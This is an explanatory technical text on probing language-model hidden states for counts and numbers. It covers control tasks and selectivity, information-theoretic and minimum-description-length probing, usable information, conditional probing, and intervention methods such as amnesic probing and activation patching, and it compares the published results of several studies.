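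Researchers can make a probe more selective by limiting it. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of the tagging network from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the real task stayed almost the same, at 97.2 percent, while its accuracy on the control task fell to 80.6 percent. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tagging, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. Dropout, which switches off random values during training, did not help the tagging networks, although it was the most popular way of limiting probes at the time.

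The probes also made different mistakes. The one-layer network often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. The linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of plurals and of names. If so, the network created a category of plural names that ELMo had not represented as one.

Nonlinear probes are sometimes more selective. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, trained a two-layer probe on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The probe tagged 96 percent of words correctly and reached 63 percent on a control task, a selectivity of 33 points. However, they stopped the control training after as many steps as the real task had taken, and the probe might have memorized more with further training.

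### When accuracy and selectivity favour different layers

Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare hidden states from different places. They probed both of ELMo's layers, as well as an untrained network with random weights that received ELMo's word embeddings as input. For the linear tagging probe, the results in percent were as follows, with the control accuracies in the first and third rows obtained by subtraction:

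| Hidden states | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes for parts of speech are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity is higher on the second layer, by a much wider margin. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily identify the word from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, and use that to predict the tag. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, yet the probe is nearly as accurate there, so more of its accuracy probably comes from something that ELMo computed from the context.

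The untrained network shows this more clearly. Its control accuracy is more than 10 points higher than the second layer's, while its accuracy is only 0.3 points lower. The similar accuracy therefore may not mean that ELMo's training contributed almost nothing to that layer. This reading assumes that control accuracy measures memorization, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that it also depends on the hidden states themselves.

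Comparing probe scores for number values across layers could mislead in the same way. An early layer may give the best R² for written numerals because the token is easiest to recognize there, but a later layer with a slightly lower R² may represent the value better.

### The same test for numerals

To build a control task for numerals, take the hidden states for the numerals 0 to 99, each in 15 different sentences, and proceed as follows:

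1. Fit a probe to the real values on 80 percent of the sentences, and record its R² on the rest.
2. Shuffle the 100 values among the 100 numerals. "37" might now have the value 82 in every sentence, and "38" the value 5.
3. Fit a new probe to the shuffled values, using the same sentences and the same way of choosing the ridge penalty, and record its R².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other shuffles, and compare the results with the real R².

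Shuffling doesn't change the mean or the spread of the values, so the R² figures are comparable. We need to fit a new probe for each shuffle, because the original probe's failure on shuffled values would tell us nothing about what it could have memorized. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) turns this comparison into a statistical test. It refits the model for each shuffle and checks whether the real R² is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones. It also warns that a model can pass this test and still predict poorly.

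Some researchers compare errors instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, shuffles the targets ten times and calculates

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / average error on the control task)

If a probe for the numerals 0 to 99 is off by 5 on average and the control probes are off by 25, the error reduction is 0.8.

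If R² is 0.99 for the real values and 0.95 for the shuffled ones, the probe can store almost any list of values, so the 0.99 is poor evidence that the network represents magnitude. We can find out more by fitting the probe to 80 of the numerals and testing it on the other 20, which never appear in its training data. With shuffled values, R² will be around 0 or below, since a lookup can't help with new numerals. If R² for the real values falls from 0.99 to 0.6, much of the original score came from the lookup.

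As a different control, Zhu and colleagues generated a third random number for each addition question, with as many digits as the two in the question, and trained probes to predict it. The probes for the numbers in the question always had lower errors, which shows that they used more than the number of digits. The comparison does not test for a lookup, because the control number changes with every question and a probe has no fixed value to store for "37".

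The choice of score matters here because length alone predicts a number's logarithm with an R² of about 0.99, so even a perfect real probe would beat a control probe by only about 0.01. Zhu and colleagues compared mean squared errors, which show the difference much better. Their data also include a check on the probes. At positions before the second number appears, the model has no information about it, and the probes for that number did about as badly there as the control probes.

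### Held-out counts

A probe could look up a numeral's value from its token, but it can't do this for a count, because passages with five cats contain different words. The network's states for these passages must have something in common before the probe can assign them the same value. But the order of the counts may still come from the probe. Garcia's prompts had only six different counts, so if the states for each count formed a separate cluster, a probe with 4,096 weights could assign the six numbers to the clusters in any order.

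A researcher could check for this by relabelling whole counts, so that every one-cat passage gets an 8, every two-cat passage a 3, and so on. If the probe fits these labels as well as the real ones, the network may have six unordered categories. The researcher could also leave all five-cat passages out of training. If the probe then estimates 5 for them, their states must lie between those for three and eight cats in about the right place, which an arbitrary set of categories would not produce.

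Dai and Fan did this systematically, holding out whole counts in each fold so that every estimate is for a count the probe did not see in training. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.2 to 3.2 items across models and layers, and within each model it grew two- to six-fold from the earliest layer probed to the last. Venkatesh's 13-prompt experiment also tests held-out counts, since leaving out a prompt leaves out its count.

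This test can't be used on multiclass probes. If the training data for the multiclass probe in *RepProbe* contained no clips with 12 repetitions, there would be no examples to fit its row of weights for 12 so that it gives the highest score when it should.

When a count is held out for testing, the training data usually still includes nearby counts, so a good result is evidence only that the probe can interpolate. The probes in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* could interpolate but failed on counts beyond their training range, so researchers need to report which counts they held out.

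### Why shuffled counts are a weaker control

Control tasks based on word types don't work for counts. A word's type largely determines its part of speech and completely determines the value of a numeral, but no single word determines how many cats a passage mentions. If every cat prompt ends in the same question mark, a control task that gave each word type a random number would give the last position of every prompt the same number, and a probe reading that position would only have to return a constant. Belinkov notes that these control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences.

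Several counting studies shuffle the answers among the individual prompts instead. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, probes trained on shuffled lengths were right about 7 percent of the time, while probes trained on the true lengths were right 85 to 96 percent of the time on lists that the models had counted wrongly. In *RepProbe*, a probe trained on shuffled labels was off by 6.57 repetitions on average. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) probed LLaVA-NeXT, a model that accepts images and text, for the number of objects in a picture. With shuffled labels, the probes were right about 24 percent of the time on the visual states and 9 percent on the states used for the response. The researchers take the poor results with shuffled labels as support for their probing method.

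The low control scores don't measure how much the probe can memorize, unlike scores on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. If every prompt gets an unrelated count, nothing the probe memorizes from the training prompts can help it on the test prompts, so it will score close to chance whatever its size. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a narrower purpose for this control, which is to test whether the probe's performance depends on the link between labels and hidden states rather than on the balance of the labels or the fitting procedure alone. That study therefore adds other checks, such as leaving entire types of scenario out of the training data.

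Always guessing the same number can be a stricter baseline than a probe trained on shuffled labels. In the list experiment, always answering with the most common length was right on 11 to 26 percent of the same lists, while the shuffled probes were right on 7 percent. Similarly, if all counts from 1 to 20 are equally common, always guessing 10 gives an average error of 5. The control probe in *RepProbe* had an average error of 6.57, close to the 6.65 average difference between two random numbers from that range.

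A shuffle also breaks every other link between the inputs and the counts. A probe that uses only the length of the text would easily outperform a shuffled control, and length can be a strong clue. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the length of a word alone predicted how often a letter occurs in it with 44 percent accuracy, compared with 31 percent for always giving the most common answer.

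Near-copies of the same input cause a similar problem. Imagine a dataset with 20 slightly different versions of each passage, divided at random into training and test sets. A probe could do well on the test set by recognizing each passage and recalling its count from training. If we shuffle the counts among individual prompts, recognizing the passage no longer helps, because its 20 versions have different random counts. The control score is then low, and we could wrongly conclude that the real score doesn't depend on recognizing passages. If we instead give all 20 versions the same random count, a probe that recognizes passages will also do well on the control task, and we will notice the problem. We therefore have to assign one random answer to each thing the probe might recognize, which is the word in part-of-speech tagging and the passage here.

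### Random answers by position

In many experiments, the probe might detect a token's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which isn't about counting, includes a control task for this. The researchers let a model reason step by step, copied single hidden states from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied state. Earlier work had found that states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict well by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurred.

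They used two controls:

- **Origin control.** All states at the same position get the same random label. Every 40th state might count as a success and every 41st as a failure. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position.
- **Within-position control.** The real labels stay at their positions, but the researchers shuffle them among the questions. If 30 percent of the 40th states succeeded, 30 percent still do, though for different questions. A probe can use only the success rate of each position.

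The scores are AUROC values, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, with 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over 25 tasks, they were:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can identify positions to some extent, but success rates by position explain only a small part of their performance. The real probe did better than the within-position control for all 50 combinations of model and task. It also did better than the origin control in every case but one, a task on which the Qwen probe did little better than guessing anyway.

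Both controls would work for a running count. An origin control would assign a random number to each token position and measure how well a probe can memorize those numbers. A within-position control would shuffle the true running counts among passages at the same position. If passages have three cats on average by the 50th token, the control probe can learn to predict 3 there, and the real probe has to do better. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* in effect includes such a control, because each of its probes reads a single fixed position. With the counts shuffled among strings at position 64, about 10 percent of the rounded estimates were right, compared with over 99 percent for the real counts.

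A real running count never falls, but shuffling the labels at each position separately can produce a count that goes from 4 to 2 to 5 within one passage. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this by giving each input the complete sequence of labels from another input. It tested networks on three tasks that require keeping track of something while reading, including one with nested brackets. On that task, a guess based on position alone is right 24.2 percent of the time. The control probes stayed within 0.1 points of this, and the real probes reached 100 percent.

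Shuffling the counts between rows at the same position can't show whether a probe reads the count or just the position if the position determines the count, as it does in rows of identical items. The shuffle then changes nothing, so the control probe does exactly as well as the real one, even if the network does keep a count.

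## The view that probing measures only how easily a number can be extracted

Control tasks are meant to separate good scores that come from the network's representation from those that come from the probe's own learning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, rejects this distinction as a "false dichotomy". If a hidden state identifies the input, it contains everything that the input determines, including any count. On this view, a probe's score can only show how easily that kind of probe extracts the count.

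### Why every layer contains the count

Let S be the text, R the network's hidden states for S, and C the count. The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about the count, measured in bits, and the mutual information I(C; R) is how much of that uncertainty knowing R removes.

Suppose that two different texts never produce the same hidden states. There is then a function g that recovers the text from the states, so that g(R) = S. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

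I(C; S) ≥ I(C; R) ≥ I(C; g(R)) = I(C; S)

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the terms are equal. If passages mention from 1 to 10 cats, with every count equally likely, the text contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information about the count, and so do the hidden states at every layer. The count is therefore trivially "in" layer 12, as it is in every other layer.

The argument requires the mapping from texts to states to be invertible. Pimentel and colleagues call this a mild assumption, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences and two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to produce exactly the same vector. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

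Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version for transformers that generate text. It holds even for the final hidden state at the last position alone. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the network's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is either 0 for all weights or 0 only on a set of weights with probability 0. Some weights give the two prompts different states, so randomly chosen weights do so with probability 1, and this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The proof doesn't cover networks with rounded weights or with activation functions that have a sharp corner, such as ReLU. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers never found two prompts with the same state.

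The proof applies to networks with random weights too, so an untrained transformer also "contains" the number of cats.

Invertibility is a reasonable assumption for counting ten cats in a paragraph, but less so for counting identical words in a very long row. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more. It proves that, under certain conditions on how the network encodes position, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. The states can still differ in exact arithmetic, so this doesn't contradict the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues. But language models often run at low precision, where the difference can disappear, and the network then can't distinguish n repetitions from n + 1.

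### What is left for the score to measure

A probe that gives each possible count a probability has an average loss, in bits, of

loss = H(C) − I(C; R) + KL

where KL, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. A better probe has a smaller KL and gives a closer estimate of the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

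In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) use the same equation to defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. A probe's loss can be low because the mutual information is high, which they attribute to the representation, or because the KL divergence is small, which they attribute to the probe.

But if the states identify the text, the mutual information can't differ between layers. Suppose a probe has a loss of 1.5 bits at layer 2 and 0.3 bits at layer 12. Because the text determines the count, H(C) and I(C; R) are both 3.32 bits and cancel out, so the entire loss is KL divergence. The 1.2-bit improvement therefore means only that this kind of probe can extract the count better from layer 12 than from layer 2.

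### Changing the hidden states instead of the labels

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but object to random labels. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Choosing probes for high selectivity also favours those that memorize badly, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

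They propose control functions, which keep the real labels and simplify the hidden states. For example, a control function c can replace the state at each word with a fixed embedding of that word. The gain for a property T is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

To estimate the gain, they train one probe on the original states and another on the simplified ones, and compare the losses. They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, with fastText word embeddings as the simpler version. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five languages. It was highest for Korean, at 0.27 bits, and lowest for Turkish, at −0.13 bits. For the grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in all eleven languages but at most about 12 percent of the total uncertainty.

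The true gain can't be negative if BERT's state identifies the word, so the negative estimates must come from probes that failed to extract information from BERT that they could extract from fastText. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information about T that a sentence adds to the word alone, which depends on the language rather than on BERT.

For counts, the gain depends heavily on the control function. The question mark at the end of a cat prompt always has the same embedding, so the gain over that embedding is the full 3.32 bits. The length of the text is a stricter control, and the sum of all the token embeddings in the passage is stricter still. That sum generally determines how often "cat" occurs, so the true gain over it would be 0.

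Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent if one measures both in bits of loss. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task the word determines the label, and probes can often identify the word from the state. The experimental support is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave similarly low correlations.

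### Random labels on a random network

*Probing via Prompting*, by Li, Cotterell and Sachan, challenges control tasks more directly. If only the probe can learn random labels, its accuracy on them shouldn't depend on which network produced the hidden states. The researchers tested this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with random weights. They gave every word a random part of speech and compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a short series of vectors to place before the text and lets the network itself output the label. Accuracy on the random labels, in percent, was:

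| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear probe | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. This can make selectivity a misleading way to compare probes. On trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, and the linear probe has the highest, at 40.8. Yet prompting seems to learn the least by itself. On the random network, it labeled the real parts of speech with 13.1 percent accuracy, barely above the 12.6 percent from always guessing the most common one, while the linear probe reached 38.8 percent.

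The objection affects linear probes less than the other methods, since the linear probes' control accuracy fell by only 13 points. Random weights don't always lower control accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the untrained network had a higher control accuracy than either layer of ELMo. A likely reason is that this network received ELMo's trained word embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2.

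The best defense of selectivity is that its dependence on the hidden states helps when comparing layers with the same kind of probe, because control accuracy then shows how easily the probe can identify the word at each layer. Hewitt and Liang interpreted their ELMo results this way, as a sign that probes on some layers relied more on word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses its random labels for each position in the same way. This use of selectivity is compatible with the view in this section, because control accuracy measures how easily a probe can extract a possible shortcut.

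### The cost of sending the counts

Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future work define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not do so themselves. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure it as the length of a message from Alice to Bob. Both know the hidden states, but only Alice knows the correct labels, such as counts. She has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

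If they share a probe that assigns the correct count a probability p, sending that count takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit if p is one half, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for an uninformed guess between 1 and 10. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to get one.

In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. They then use this probe to encode the next block. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S and there are K possible labels, the total length is

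L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their hidden states)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Take 800 passages with 1 to 10 cats, and blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. With made-up losses for two layers, the message lengths are:

| Passages | Layer 4, bits per count | Layer 4, total | Layer 12, bits per count | Layer 12, total |
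|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3.32 | 332 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 101–200 | 2.5 | 250 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 1.8 | 360 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 1.0 | 400 | 0.4 | 160 |
| All | | 1,342 | | 712 |

Without a probe, the message would take 2,658 bits. Probes trained on all 800 passages might be almost equally accurate at the two layers, but the code for layer 4 is nearly twice as long because the probe there needs many more examples to learn the counts.

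Voita and Titov found such differences in ELMo. On its word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers predicted random part-of-speech labels with 96.3 percent accuracy and real ones with 93.7 percent. But the online code needed 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was misleading for eight of ten versions of the probe, while code length distinguished the real task from the random one for all ten.

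They also used a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and got similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the online code gave much tighter estimates. With either code, the length depends on the number of examples, so one can compare layers only on the same dataset.

### Information that a given probe can use

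Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the kinds of predictor that count. If V is a family of predictors, such as all linear probes, the usable information about C in R is

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | R)

H_V(C | R) is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can achieve from the hidden states, and H_V(C) is the lowest loss without them. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V consists of linear regressions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information is R² times the variance of the count. The layer-by-layer R² curves in counting studies therefore already show usable information, apart from a constant factor.

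Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the content far easier to use. Spacing the clock-face numbers along a line likewise adds no information but makes them far easier for a linear regression to extract.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) respond to Pimentel and colleagues on this basis in *Conditional probing*. If we gave every sentence its own arbitrary integer, that integer would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's hidden states do, though it would be much less useful. They accept the mathematics but conclude that the goal of probing isn't to estimate mutual information.

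Their own method measures what a layer adds to a baseline B, such as the input embeddings. The usual comparison trains one probe on the layer and another on B, and subtracts the scores. This penalizes a layer for losing anything that was in B, even if the layer has added something new. In conditional probing, the first probe receives B and the layer's hidden state together, while the second receives B alone. The difference is an estimate of

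I_V(R → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to re-examine the two layers of ELMo. For a set of 17 parts of speech, the usual comparison showed 0.20 bits more information in the first layer than in the embeddings, and 0.16 bits more in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the gap between the layers came from information that was already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to decline in later layers, but the part that the embeddings lacked persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the pattern.

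The embeddings may be a poor baseline for a count at the last position, as they were for control functions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) chooses a baseline to suit the scientific question and pairs it with a ceiling, the best prediction possible from the full input. In the cat example, the baseline could be the length of the passage, and the ceiling is 3.32 bits.

### The same layers under each measure

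Suppose that we probe three layers for the number of cats, at the last prompt position. Longer passages tend to mention more cats, and a linear probe that receives only the length gets 1.2 bits of usable information. For the control task, we give all passages of the same length the same random count. The figures below are invented, apart from the mutual information, which follows from invertibility:

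| Measure | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| Control accuracy | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| Selectivity, in points | 30 | 47 | 73 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Online code for 800 passages, in bits | 1,342 | 712 | 892 |
| Usable information, in bits | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Estimated gain over length, in bits | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Conditional information beyond length, in bits | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

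Accuracy suggests that all three layers represent the count about equally well, with layer 12 slightly ahead and layer 24 last. Mutual information doesn't distinguish them. The true gain over length would also be the same at every layer, so the differences in the estimated gain come from the probes.

Ranking by selectivity reverses the order of layers 4 and 24. A probe at layer 4 can easily read the passage's length and may use it to guess the count, but a probe at layer 24 mostly can't read the length. Layer 4 also does worse under the online code, because the probe needs many examples there.

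Conditional information changes the conclusion about layer 24 again, because a probe that is given the length gets as much information about the count from layer 24 as from layer 12. The drop in accuracy between them therefore comes from the length being harder to read at layer 24, not from a loss of information about the count. Layer 12 is still where a linear unit could best read the count, since such a unit wouldn't receive the length separately.

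### What training changes

On this view, ease of extraction is still a real property of a network, and training changes it. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that had the same word embeddings but random weights above them. They trained probes to label phrases, for example as noun phrases. The online code for the labels was 1,149 kilobits long using the embeddings alone, 1,081 using the first random layer, and 570 using the first trained layer. If both networks are invertible, their states contain the same information about the phrases, but ELMo's training made it much easier to extract.

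On this view, a rise in a probe's score from one layer to the next does not by itself show that the number was absent at the first layer and present at the second. There is also no further fact, beyond how easily the number can be extracted, about whether the network or the probe computed it. This second claim seems too strong, because a network that has already added up the cats differs from one that has only preserved the words and left the adding to the probe. But the difference is in how easily the total can be extracted, and a suitably limited probe can detect it.

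Researchers who accept the view still disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues favour the strongest available, which makes sense for estimating mutual information but tends to hide differences in how easily properties can be extracted. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. For numbers, a linear family tests the hypothesis that a single unit in the next layer could extract the value.

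## The view that only interventions show that a number is used

An accurate linear probe shows that a unit in the next layer could extract a number. But some researchers hold that a network represents the number only if its later computation depends on it. On this view, a probe may find a number that the network doesn't use, just as a mechanic can work out a car's speed from the sound of its engine even though the car doesn't use the sound to drive.

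### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding gave this view a philosophical form in a 2023 paper on how to operationalize representation in language processing. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarizes her proposal, activations have to meet three criteria before they count as a representation of a property. For the number of cats in a passage, the criteria would be:

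- Information: the hidden state carries information about the number of cats.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the hidden state could, in principle, be wrong about the number of cats.

A probe tests only whether a number can be read from a hidden state, while interventions such as patching and ablation test whether the model uses that state. A state can also hold the wrong number, which makes it possible to explain errors. Suppose a passage mentions five cats, a probe reads four from the hidden state, and the model answers "4". If the model uses this state, the wrong count in it can explain the wrong answer. Researchers can also create such a case deliberately by copying the state from a passage with four cats into the run with five.

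*Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with two parts of this. It drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour by itself. It also objects to Harding tying use to a particular task. If a model uses its count when asked how many cats there are, but not when asked for their names, the same hidden state would represent the count in one task and not in the other. This makes claims about representation less general. For experiments, though, the restriction seems right, because an intervention shows use only for the kind of prompt researchers tried it on.

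### Amnesic probing

The experimental case for this view began with a 2020 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that language models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, cites this finding as a reason to distrust causal claims based on probes, and proposes a test. If a network uses a property, removing that property from its hidden states should change its behaviour.

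To remove a property, such as a word's part of speech, researchers train a linear probe for it and remove the directions the probe uses from the hidden states. They repeat this with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance. They then pass the altered states to the layer that predicts words and compare its predictions with the original ones. Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words.

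*Much Easier Said Than Done* found a similar gap in four image-recognition networks. Removing the units that linear probes picked out as especially informative reduced accuracy only slightly, and in some cases not at all. A unit's informativeness and average activity together predicted the drop in accuracy better than informativeness alone. A probe can put a large weight on a rarely active unit, even though the network's later layers may receive very little from it.

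### Reading and writing directions

To remove or change a number, researchers need to know which direction to edit. The probe's weights are an obvious choice, but they need not match the direction along which the network writes the number, as the "cat" and "happy" example of Garg and colleagues showed, and the two can be very different.

Suppose a hidden state has two values. The network writes the count k along (1, 0), and some unrelated property u along (c, 1):

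h = k(1, 0) + u(c, 1) = (k + cu, u)

The first value alone predicts the count poorly if u varies a lot. A probe with weights (1, −c) subtracts cu and returns k + cu − cu = k. The cosine between these weights and the writing direction is 1/√(1 + c²). For c = 10, this is 0.10, so the two directions are almost perpendicular even though the probe recovers k exactly.

Now take a passage with k = 5 and u = 2, whose state is (25, 2), and raise the probe's estimate from 5 to 6 in two ways:

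| Edit | New state | Probe's estimate | First value rises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the writing direction | (26, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| A step along the probe's weights | (25.01, 1.90) | 6 | 0.01 |

If a later layer reads the count the same way the probe does, both edits will work. But if u hardly varies in practice, the first value is a good enough estimate of the count, and a later layer may use that instead. The edit along the probe's weights would then have almost no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the count.

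Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way. Removing the probe's direction from (25, 2) gives about (24.95, 2.50). The probe now returns 0, but the value that represents u has risen by about 25%. If the network's answer gets worse, the change to u may be the reason.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode what a person is seeing or doing from brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 how to convert a decoder's weights into the pattern of activity that goes with the decoded quantity. For a single quantity, the conversion is

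a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the recordings, or here of the hidden states. In the example, if k and u are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, Σ has the rows (101, 10) and (10, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −10) gives (1, 0), the writing direction.

Reversing the regression, so that it predicts the hidden state from the count, gives the same answer only if u doesn't vary with the count. If u rises by 0.1 on average with each additional cat, the regression returns (2, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), because the coefficients for the count then include the effect of u. Measuring u and including it in the regression fixes this.

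### A count direction fitted from inputs

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* uses this kind of reversed regression on a task that requires a running count. Small transformers read random strings of four symbols: a, a⁻¹, b and b⁻¹. X is the number of a's so far minus the number of a⁻¹'s, and Y is the same for b. A third number, Z, starts at 0. Each b adds the current value of X to Z, and each b⁻¹ subtracts it. The strings aab, aba and baa all end with X = 2 and Y = 1, but their Z values are 2, 1 and 0 respectively, so a network can't work out Z from the final counts alone. The three trained networks predicted all three numbers correctly about 98 percent of the time after the first 16 symbols.

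At the 64th symbol, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts 256 activation values in the first attention layer from X, Y, Z, the total number of a's and a⁻¹'s, and the current symbol. The coefficients of X give a direction β, the expected change in the activations when X rises by 1 and the other inputs to the regression stay the same. The researchers then added 2β or −2β to the activations for new strings and measured the change in the predicted Z.

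If the network uses X to update Z, raising X should raise Z when the current symbol is b and lower it when the symbol is b⁻¹. On average, Z changed in these directions. The average change was smaller, but not zero, when the symbol was a or a⁻¹.

The paper cautions that β may still contain something other than the count, because the regression adjusts only for the properties it includes. The random control direction was also not exactly the same length as β. Another of the paper's tests suggests that the edit is far from a clean change of count. Adding two units of X at the first layer should raise the network's own prediction of X by 2, but raised it by only 0.001, 0.18 and 0.001 in the three networks.

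The researchers also copied activations between pairs of strings. In each pair, they changed the symbol just before the 32nd or 64th position from a to a⁻¹ or the reverse, which changes X by 2 and leaves everything else about the pair the same at that point. If the current symbol is b, its contribution to Z should change by 2 as well, so the experiment has a predicted size of effect. In the table, a response of 1 means that the average prediction of Z moved by the full amount:

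| Network | Response to copied keys and values | Predictions that moved by exactly 2 | Response to the linear component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 83% | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 27% | −0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 61% | −0.00001 |

In the third attention layer, the researchers copied the whole keys and values, which are the vectors through which other positions get information from this one. For the last column, they changed only one direction in the output of the second layer's MLP. They had fitted this direction to the amount that the current symbol adds to Z. A linear probe could follow this amount. When the researchers replaced the MLP's input, the probe's estimate changed 65 to 98 percent as much as it should have. But changing that one direction had practically no effect on the networks' predictions.

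The copied vectors clearly affect the output, but they may contain features other than the count. The single direction is specific to the count, but the network doesn't seem to respond to it. The paper therefore concludes that the tests do not isolate the count as the cause.

### Stack depth in a one-layer transformer

Other researchers remove a number instead of changing it. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, studied strings that mix several kinds of brackets. Each kind has a depth, which is the number of brackets of that kind opened so far minus the number closed. A one-layer transformer with 64 values in each hidden state learned to predict which symbols may come next, and eventually made no mistakes on the validation strings.

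Singh trained a linear classifier to read the depth of each kind of bracket from the final hidden state. The classifier has a row of weights for each possible depth, so it doesn't have one obvious direction to remove. Singh used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that accounts for the most variation in the weights, ablated it partly or completely, and passed the altered state straight to the output head. The fraction of strings that the model handled without error fell to nearly 0, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the model needs its representation of depth.

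Accuracy on whole strings makes the damage look worse than accuracy at individual positions, which fell less. If a model is right at 95 percent of positions and its errors are independent, it will get only about 8 percent of 50-symbol strings completely right.

The result also gives little evidence about whether the network uses depth as a number. An opening bracket may always come next, and a closing bracket may come next whenever its kind has a depth above 0. The output head therefore only needs information about whether each depth is 0, and the experiment can't distinguish a network that uses a depth of 7 from one that uses only the fact that some bracket is open.

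The output head is a fixed linear map, so it couldn't switch to a second copy of the depth if the hidden state had one. The sharp fall therefore doesn't support Singh's inference that there is no second copy to compensate for the loss. To find out whether the depth is still in the altered states, one has to train a new probe on them.
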